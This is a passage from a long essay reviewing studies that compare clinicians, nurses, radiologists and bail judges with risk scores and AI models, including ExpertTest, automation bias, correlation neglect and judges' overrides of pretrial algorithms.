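People who develop decision aids for emergency doctors seldom test whether the doctors need them. *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment* (Schriger, Elder and Cooper, 2017) reviewed all 2,060 research articles published in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015. Of these, 171 evaluated an aid, which could be anything from a single blood test to a formal points score. Forty of the 171 used old databases, so the researchers couldn't ask doctors for predictions. Only 15 of the other 131 compared the aid with a doctor's unaided judgement.

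Schriger and colleagues found six more comparisons in other publications, for a total of 21. The aid was better than the doctors in two of the 21.

This is almost the reverse of the 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and others, in which clinicians seldom beat the formula. But "not better" includes ties, which Grove and Meehl counted in the formula's favour because it costs less. An emergency doctor, however, has to examine the patient anyway, so a score that is only as good as the doctor takes extra time without improving accuracy. Schriger and colleagues' sample also comes from one journal, and researchers who choose to compare their aids with doctors may not be typical of those who develop aids.

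### Why these doctors did better than the psychologists

The 2000 meta-analysis included medical predictions, and most clinicians in it also had access to more information, so neither the subject matter nor the extra information alone can explain the difference.

The kind of extra information doctors have is a better explanation. A college counsellor who interviews a student learns about the student's manner, which may have little to do with grades. An emergency doctor can see that a patient is grey, sweating or struggling to finish a sentence, and these signs come from the illness itself. The doctor's question is also easier in one respect, because a clot or an infection is already present when the doctor judges, whereas a parole board has to predict future events.

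The doctors were also compared with weaker scores. Burgess's parole score used 21 facts, but qSOFA, one of the sepsis scores, counts only three signs. Its designers wanted a score that staff could work out at the bedside in seconds. Some of the other scores in these studies were originally designed for a different purpose, such as grading organ failure. Only the sepsis study gives an AUC for a model fitted to the same patients, and that model came much closer to matching the doctors.

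Feedback may be a third reason. A scan can confirm or rule out a clot on the same day, and intensive-care doctors see most of their patients recover or die. These conditions are close to those Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition, and experienced doctors' advantage in judging clots fits their theory. But none of these studies measured how much feedback the doctors got. Emergency doctors seldom hear what happened to the patients they sent home, so they learn more about their false alarms than about the cases they missed.

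### Shuffling the doctors' decisions

Alur and colleagues designed a test, called ExpertTest, that can show whether a doctor knows anything that a formula could not extract from the same data. Comparing a doctor with a weak score cannot show this, because a better formula might extract more from the data. They tried the test on patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

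The doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools or has fainted during this illness. The score leaves out other relevant facts that a doctor can ask about, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

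The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals from 2014 to 2018. Alur and colleagues treated each admission as a prediction of a serious outcome. A serious outcome meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and returning with more bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one.

The test has five steps:

1. Find pairs of patients who are identical on all nine facts.
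2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' two decisions, so that the patient who went home now counts as admitted and the other way round. Leave the outcomes as they were.
3. Count how many decisions in this shuffled data set are wrong.
4. Repeat the shuffling 1,000 times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones, counting ties as half.

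If the doctors knew nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, it would be luck which of two patients with identical facts they admitted, and their real decisions would fit about as well as a typical shuffled set. If the real decisions fit better than nearly all the shuffled sets, luck is a poor explanation.

Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair affects the result only when they admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a serious outcome. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 44 met this condition. In 42 of them, the doctors had admitted the patient with the serious outcome and sent the other home, so a swap would have made the predictions worse. In the other two, it would have made them better.

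None of the 1,000 shuffled data sets fit as well as the real decisions. Without private information, each of the 44 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as favourable to the doctors as 42 to 2 would be about one in 18 billion.

The doctors' apparent insight might come only from reading the exact blood test, blood pressure and pulse values, which the score converts into a few coarse bands. To check this, Alur and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of patients matched on the exact values. No pair matched perfectly, but most were very close. Among 1,000 pairs, 36 swaps made the predictions worse and six made them better. The coarse bands may therefore explain some of the doctors' apparent insight, but probably not most of it.

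### Why accuracy is the wrong yardstick

The same doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right for 79%. These accuracy figures combine two very different kinds of error. The table uses the published percentages to estimate how many of each kind would occur among 1,000 such patients, of whom 420 would have a serious outcome.

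| Who is admitted | Accuracy | Serious cases sent home | Needless admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 55% | 4 | 440 |
| Score above 0 | 53% | 4 | 470 |
| Score above 1 | 60% | 8 | 390 |
| Score above 2 | 66% | 13 | 330 |
| Score above 7 | 79% | 113 | 90 |

The most accurate rule would send home 113 people with a serious outcome, compared with about four for the doctors, but it would avoid about 350 needless admissions. The rule is better overall only if a missed case does less than about three times the harm of a needless night or two in hospital. Few doctors would accept that assumption when a missed patient could bleed to death at home.

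The comparison is fairer when the score is set to the doctors' level of caution. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) note in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* that, under guidelines, a decision rule for these patients should catch at least 99% of serious cases. Only the "above 0" threshold in the table does so. The doctors caught the same share and needlessly admitted about 440 in every 1,000 patients, compared with 470 for the score. That difference is larger than the margin of error, so the doctors did slightly better than the score at this level of caution.

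ExpertTest doesn't require weighing missed cases against needless admissions. A swap within an informative pair either adds one of each or removes one of each, so the 42 to 2 result is the same however much worse one considers a missed case to be.

### What the test leaves open

The result shows that the doctors had information beyond the nine facts, but that information may have been in the hospital's computers. The nine facts leave out the patient's age, other blood tests, past admissions and medicines. If the doctors admitted the older of two otherwise identical patients, they would pass the test, but so would a formula that included age. Matching patients on the full record would settle this, but almost no two patients would then be alike. Even with nine facts, the 2,893 patients in the 2024 study by Alur and colleagues fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

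The decision to admit can also affect the outcome. An admitted patient may get a procedure for bleeding that would have stopped by itself at home. That admission then counts as correct, and so does the decision to send home an identical patient who recovers. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and because the data include patients who came back. But the data cover only returns to the same hospital system, so a discharged patient who bled again and went elsewhere also counts as a correct discharge. Both errors make the doctors look better informed than they were.

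Differences between the three hospitals could have a similar effect. If one hospital both admitted more patients and performed more procedures, comparing its admitted patients with discharged patients from the other two would often favour the doctors. They would then pass the test even if they had noticed nothing about the individual patients.

A very small probability that the result was luck also doesn't measure how useful the doctors' information is. The evidence comes from only 44 of the 1,000 pairs, because the doctors admitted 86% of patients and so rarely treated the two patients in a pair differently. In the 2024 study, Alur and colleagues sorted the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further, and the doctors' decisions still tracked the outcomes within these groups. But when the researchers added the decisions to the forecasts for 724 new patients,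 the mean squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be chance. A cautious doctor's yes-or-no decision conveys little of what the doctor knows, and a probability estimate might convey more.

### Models that read the notes

Newer models can use much more than nine facts, including nurses' and doctors' notes. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested one in the emergency departments of New York's Mount Sinai Health System. They trained it on patients' histories, vital signs and triage notes (which a nurse writes when a patient arrives) from about 1.8 million past visits. Then 574 triage nurses predicted whether the patient would be admitted for 46,912 new visits.

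The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time, and the model 86.7%. Here too, the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because only about a fifth of the patients were admitted and a rule that always predicted "no" would have been right about 80% of the time. When set to flag anyone with at least a 30% chance of admission, the model identified 71% of the patients who were later admitted, compared with 65% for the nurses.

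Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not help. The combination was right 86.2% of the time, slightly less than the model alone. The method of combining them could hardly have shown whether the nurses' predictions contained useful extra information, so this result conflicts less with those for doctors than it seems to. The nurse's and the model's predictions each counted as one vote, and the combination predicted admission only if more than half of the votes favoured it. Taken literally, this means both had to predict admission, so a nurse could overrule the model only when it predicted admission.

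The model also already included much of the nurses' judgement, because it used their notes and the urgency level they assign at triage, which was one of its three strongest predictors. As with the CONCERN score, a nurse's opinion adds little to a model that has learned from that nurse's records. Even a perfect test would not have shown whether the model can identify who needs a bed, because the outcome it predicted was admission. A model that predicts admission well has learned what the hospitals' doctors usually do, which helps with planning beds. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* (2025) presents the model mainly for that purpose.

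Nover and colleagues cite an older study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses predicted admissions less accurately than a scoring tool overall, but more accurately when they felt more certain. Cameron and colleagues proposed using the tool by default and letting a confident nurse overrule it.

Large language models can also propose a diagnosis from the record. In April 2026, *Science* published a study by Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and colleagues, who tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. Hoodline's *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026) gives the results for 76 randomly chosen emergency patients. Using the information available at triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for about 67% of them, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians. The assessors did not know which answers came from the model.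 Its lead over the better physician was about nine patients, and it shrank as more information entered the record.

The model and the physicians had the same information, as Meehl required, and Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* notes that it was limited to written documentation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes the physicians as experienced. The model still did better, as statistical methods usually did in the psychology studies. But the two physicians never saw the patients, so they lacked doctors' main advantage over the scores. The records that the model read were written by clinicians who had seen the patients.

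## Radiologists and diagnosing doctors who see an AI's answer

In most of the comparisons so far, the doctor and the model made their predictions separately. An overseer usually sees the model's answer while deciding. In principle, seeing it can only help, but people may ignore a good answer or give up a correct judgement for a wrong one. Researchers have studied this most closely in radiologists.

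### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, such as an airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung), and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

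The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image, so the history was the radiologists' private information. The history can greatly change the likely diagnosis. A cloudy patch is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

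Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. A finding counted as present if the specialists, on average, gave it a probability above 50%. The specialists had read the clinical history, which probably favoured radiologists who had read it too.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its prediction with an unaided radiologist's estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists had some information that the AI lacked. Showing them the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though it shrank the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

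The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Confident predictions that a finding was absent improved radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, but reduced accuracy among those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

Someone who used the AI's predictions correctly would not lose accuracy whenever the AI was unsure. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the AI. The formula that best described how they changed their minds was:

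log(new odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

Both weights should be 1, as long as the AI's likelihood ratio counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own knowledge. The radiologists' first error was to give the AI a weight of 0.26, which is far too low. This error alone would waste some of the AI's information, but the radiologists' judgments would still move in the right direction and improve somewhat.

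The radiologists' second error, called correlation neglect, was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Formulas that assumed the radiologists allowed for this overlap fit their behaviour much less well.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose 10% of X-rays show a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on one X-ray and puts the probability of the finding at 50%. The AI has analysed the same shadow more precisely and reports 30%. If the radiologist knows nothing else about the patient, the best estimate is 30%.

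A radiologist who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence will instead see its 30% as a sign that the finding is present, because 30% is three times the base rate. Going from 10% to 30% raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Multiplying the radiologist's own even odds by 3.9 gives a probability of 79%. The radiologist's estimate therefore rises by 29 percentage points when it should have fallen by 20.

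With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would arrive at 59%. This is still too high, but it is closer to the correct 30% than 79% is, because trusting the AI too little partly offsets the error of ignoring the overlap. Persuading doctors to trust an AI more, without teaching them to allow for the overlap, could therefore make some of their decisions worse.

The radiologists in the experiment made this mistake. When the AI reported a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's prediction, taken as independent evidence, pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the assessments.

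Private information makes the correct calculation harder. If part of the radiologist's 50% came from reading that the patient had a cough, the best estimate is above 30%, because the AI's estimate didn't account for the cough. To work out how far above, the radiologist would have to separate the cough's effect on the 50% from the shadow's.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case if radiologists keep making these errors. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed case costs less than $100. If a missed case is costly enough, radiologists should decide 51% of cases, mostly those in which the AI is unsure. They should usually do so without seeing the AI's prediction, partly because they were no faster with it. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist and the AI together.

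### Which radiologists gain

The effect was close to zero on average, but it also varied between radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the same radiologists across 15 findings in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. These effects are modest compared with the differences in skill, since errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

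Yu and colleagues could not predict which radiologists would gain from the AI's help. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before made no reliable difference, and neither did accuracy without the AI. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but there was no clear pattern when they used separate cases. The same-case result is misleading because a radiologist who does badly on some cases through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without help.

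The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. In the rare cases when it was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 17 points. These radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, but it could still mislead them badly.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the data with all 227 radiologists and added a measure of how well they knew their own limits, the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five points. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from the AI than others who were equally accurate, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar gaps. A typical difference between radiologists in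 either trait was associated with a difference of half to two thirds of a percentage point in improvement, while the average improvement was only half a point.

Martin's result makes sense, because people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer. But the result is tentative, because neither association was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists, and a more detailed measure of calibration did not clearly predict improvement.

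### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested for it with 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

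| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right and a very experienced one 71%, barely better than the 70% from copying every suggestion. The least experienced group did worse than copying because they also rejected about one correct suggestion in five. Since the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, the study does not show how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions they would have rated correctly without help.

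*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readers with different levels of experience. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers called the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to protect against wrong suggestions, though each group was very small.

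An AI can also change how sure doctors are without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when trainee radiologists changed a rating after seeing an AI's output, they often said that it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

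The radiologists in Dratsch's study seem to have trusted the AI too much and those in Agarwal's too little, but the two results are compatible. Anyone who gives some weight to a usually reliable AI will do worse on the cases it gets wrong. Yu and colleagues found this even among radiologists who gave the AI too little weight. To show that people trust an AI too much, researchers have to compare those losses with the gains on other cases, at the AI's real error rate. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions and then made 30% of the rest wrong, so the level of trust that seemed justified after the first ten soon became excessive.

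### Patients who contradicted the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who follow a faulty AI eventually notice that patients do not turn out as it predicted. The study included 223 doctors in two experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

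The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
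|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Drug that worked: effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 68 | 47 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 patients labelled as highly sensitive, of whom about 19 recovered, and about 17 labelled as having low sensitivity, of whom about 12 recovered. The recovery rate was the same in both groups. But doctors who treated more of the patients labelled as having low sensitivity rated the drug as more effective for that group, which suggests that they were responding partly to the number of recoveries they had seen.

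Following the label also kept the doctors from seeing the evidence they needed to question it. They left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated in the first experiment and six or seven in the second, so they rarely saw how such patients did without the drug. The feedback was quick and clear enough to meet Kahneman and Klein's standard, but the doctors' own choices made it one-sided, like the feedback an admissions officer gets.

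Vinas and colleagues did not tell the doctors whether anyone had tested the AI, and the disease was invented, so the doctors had no medical knowledge of it to draw on. The researchers accept that deferring to the system may therefore have been reasonable. This justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, doctors with a favourable attitude to AI were no more likely than the others to follow its labels.

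### Overrides in a working hospital

Evidence from real patients is harder to interpret because researchers rarely know the correct diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system who read 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism. Between 2019 and 2022, the health system introduced an AI that marks each scan as showing a clot or not. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 84% of its positive ones.

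The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully, and the override rate alone doesn't show which. Death rates hardly changed after the AI arrived, even though the average radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans each month. This is reassuring, but a small change in diagnostic accuracy wouldn't show up in overall mortality.

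Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they saw very different patients, their habits must explain part of this range. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also tracked how often radiologists inspected an alert by moving the cursor over it. Those who inspected about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the reported clots, while those who inspected few and those who inspected many both agreed with 81%. An overseer who ignores the AI can therefore have the same override rate as one who checks it carefully.

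Follow-up scans give a little information about who was right. Of the patients who had a first scan with the AI, 3.8% returned for another within 30 days. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been a false alarm, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The few patients who returned are also unlikely to be typical.

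The benefit of AI varies across other studies of image reading. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a type of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27% and raised relative sensitivity by 12%.

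### Doctors with language models

A language model can propose a diagnosis, give reasons for it and answer questions, which ought to make its evidence easier to use than the number an image classifier gives a radiologist. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* with 50 doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, along with their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Graders scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

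Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, but *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that this difference was not significant either.

Today's models are far better than GPT-4, so the trial's scores are out of date, but it is still unclear why such a capable model helped the doctors so little. They may have had too little skill and experience in prompting it, an explanation later researchers took up in *From Tool to Teammate*. Or they may have seen good answers and given them too little weight, as Agarwal's radiologists did. The trial's scores are consistent with both explanations.

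GPT-4 helped doctors more with deciding what to do next than with diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored more than six percentage points higher than those without it. The difference between the two tasks may arise because doctors can add a model's suggestion to a treatment plan without removing anything from it, whereas accepting its diagnosis often means abandoning their own.

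A more recent trial, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), tested Prof. Valmed, an AI system certified for medical use. Kremer and colleagues gave difficult rheumatology cases to 82 doctors at seven hospitals in two countries. The doctors diagnosed each case, consulted either Prof. Valmed or conventional search tools, and could then revise their answer. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22% to 33% with Prof. Valmed and from 23% to 35% with conventional search.

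The doctors with Prof. Valmed needed 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. Equal accuracy in less than half the time is a real benefit, although Yesil Science presents it as a way to make confident mistakes faster. But the trial is evidence against the idea that such software will catch doctors' mistakes. About two thirds of the final diagnoses were wrong in both groups, and the researchers found persistent overconfidence and signs of over-reliance on the AI. The doctors using the software were no more accurate, perhaps because they passed over correct suggestions or because it was no better than a search engine on these cases.

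Doctors and models can still do better together when the doctor isn't asked to combine their answers. Zöller and colleagues pooled diagnoses from both in 2025, and Vinas and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people and AI together can outperform either alone. Agarwal's formula pooled probabilities from both and raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.88. It used estimates that radiologists had made without seeing the AI's answer, so the answer could not have distorted them.

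### What a written case leaves out

The doctors in Goh's study, like the physicians compared with o1-preview, never saw the patients. A doctor who had examined them might therefore have had something to add, despite GPT-4's 92% score.

A written case also makes diagnosis easier for the model, because the writer has already decided which symptoms to mention and which test results matter. A doctor with a new patient has to choose what to ask and what to examine. Restrictions on the doctors can further widen the gap between their scores and the model's. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which a system built from language models correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The cases were exceptionally difficult, and the doctors were generalists who could not use a search engine or consult a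 colleague.

Agarwal's experiment comes closest to showing how doctors use information the AI lacks once they see its answer. The clinical history helped radiologists about as much when they could see the AI's predictions as when they could not. They kept using what only they knew, even though they combined it badly with the AI's evidence. But the history was a written record that a newer model could read, whereas a patient's colour or laboured breathing reaches a model only if someone records it.

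Researchers could measure what that kind of observation adds by asking doctors to write down a probability right after examining a patient, before they see the AI's answer. They could then apply Alur and colleagues' test to patients with the same predicted risk.

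## Judges and child-protection screeners who override risk scores

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes free or stays in jail until the case ends. Defendants who stay in jail are often there because they cannot pay the bail the judge set. The judge mainly has to predict whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence in the meantime, either of which researchers call pretrial misconduct. Many courts give the judge a risk score based on age and criminal record, much like Burgess's parole score, but the judge can override it.

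### Outcomes that nobody sees

Court records show what defendants did after a judge released them, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because judges chose whom to release.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge jails the 40 who seem most threatening and releases the other 60, six of whom commit an offence. A model trained on the released defendants puts the risk at 10% and recommends releasing everyone with such a record. If the judge's impressions were worthless, the model's estimate is right, and about four of the 40 jailed defendants would have offended. If the judge noticed real signs of risk, perhaps 16 would have, and the true risk for the whole group is 22%. The data would be the same in both cases,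 so anyone who tests the model only on released defendants is assuming that the judge had no private information.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got round the problem by using differences between judges. Courts often assign cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released offend. A strict judge releases 80 of another 100, and 12 of those released offend. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge has prevented about two offences. A model then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If five of those ten went on to offend, the model's remaining 80 include nine offenders, compared with the strict judge's 12. Researchers can count the offenders in both groups of the model's split because the lenient judge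 released all 90.

Researchers can directly test a model's recommendations to jail people whom a lenient judge released, because they can check how those people behaved after release. If the model recommends releasing people whom the judges jailed, researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved.

In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a machine-learning model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The simulation releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, so its results depend partly on estimates of how those defendants would have behaved. It also compares the model with judges who had not seen the model's predictions, so it does not show whether judges who see a score can improve on it.

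### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city. Between 2016 and 2020, the city's 62 bail judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

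Some judges override a risk score because they want to jail more or fewer people than its designers did, and those overrides don't show how well the judges predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers checked whether those defendants behaved better or worse than the 80% with the lowest scores would have.

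Angelova and colleagues again relied on the near-random assignment of cases to estimate the algorithm's result. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the rate for that whole group. The researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

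The experienced judges may have done worse than chance at choosing whom to release. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% missed a court date or faced a new arrest. The estimate for all defendants, including those in jail, is 14.7%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have missed a court date or faced a new arrest if released. However, the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the jailed defendants could have been as risky as the released ones. The evidence that the judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that they did worse than chance.

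Angelova and colleagues also point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants. But the number of people who misbehaved would have risen from about 13 to about 15 in every 100 defendants.

The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. The standard error is six percentage points, so this estimate alone cannot rule out that no judge did. Still, the differences between judges were not just luck, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

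### What the better judges knew

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They counted a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who did worse.

The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. The researchers then built a model to predict the judges' release decisions from the facts the algorithm used, much as Goldberg had modelled clinicians. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs. This suggests that the high-skill judges' departures from their usual pattern reflected useful information.

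This private information came mostly from a written report, not from intuition about the person in front of them. Judges in this city usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing, where they saw the defendant by video for less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm ignored, such as whether the defendant was homeless, and sometimes a pretrial officer's note that the defendant was a threat to a witness. Low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted misconduct poorly, and too little to aggravating factors like those the officers noted, which predicted it well. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release.

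When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the low-skill group gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill group gave more to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the evidence that some judges are better at picking out relevant facts as only suggestive, because there were few judges.

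Release conditions may also explain part of the high-skill judges' advantage. These judges were much more likely to order addiction treatment or counselling as a condition of release. If these conditions work, the judges' released defendants would behave better even if the judges were no better at telling who was dangerous. Where the advantage came from facts in a written report, a court could add those facts to the algorithm and might no longer need the judge to supply them.

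A court would also struggle to identify its best judges without studying their records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a legal background did not predict who was in the high-skill group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but the study tested so many traits that this link could be due to chance.

### Giving some judges the score and others not

A randomised trial can show what a score does to judges' decisions without any extrapolation between judges. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and eight or nine facts about criminal history. Clerks calculated it for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The counts for 1,891 first hearings, some of them from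 a later analysis of the same trial, give these results:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New offence | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The score made the judge slightly more likely to decide as it recommended, but hardly changed how often the judge imposed bail or how defendants behaved. The later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found no improvement in the judge's accuracy. It also found that always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mostly because more people who would have behaved well would have had bail imposed on them. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have been worse.

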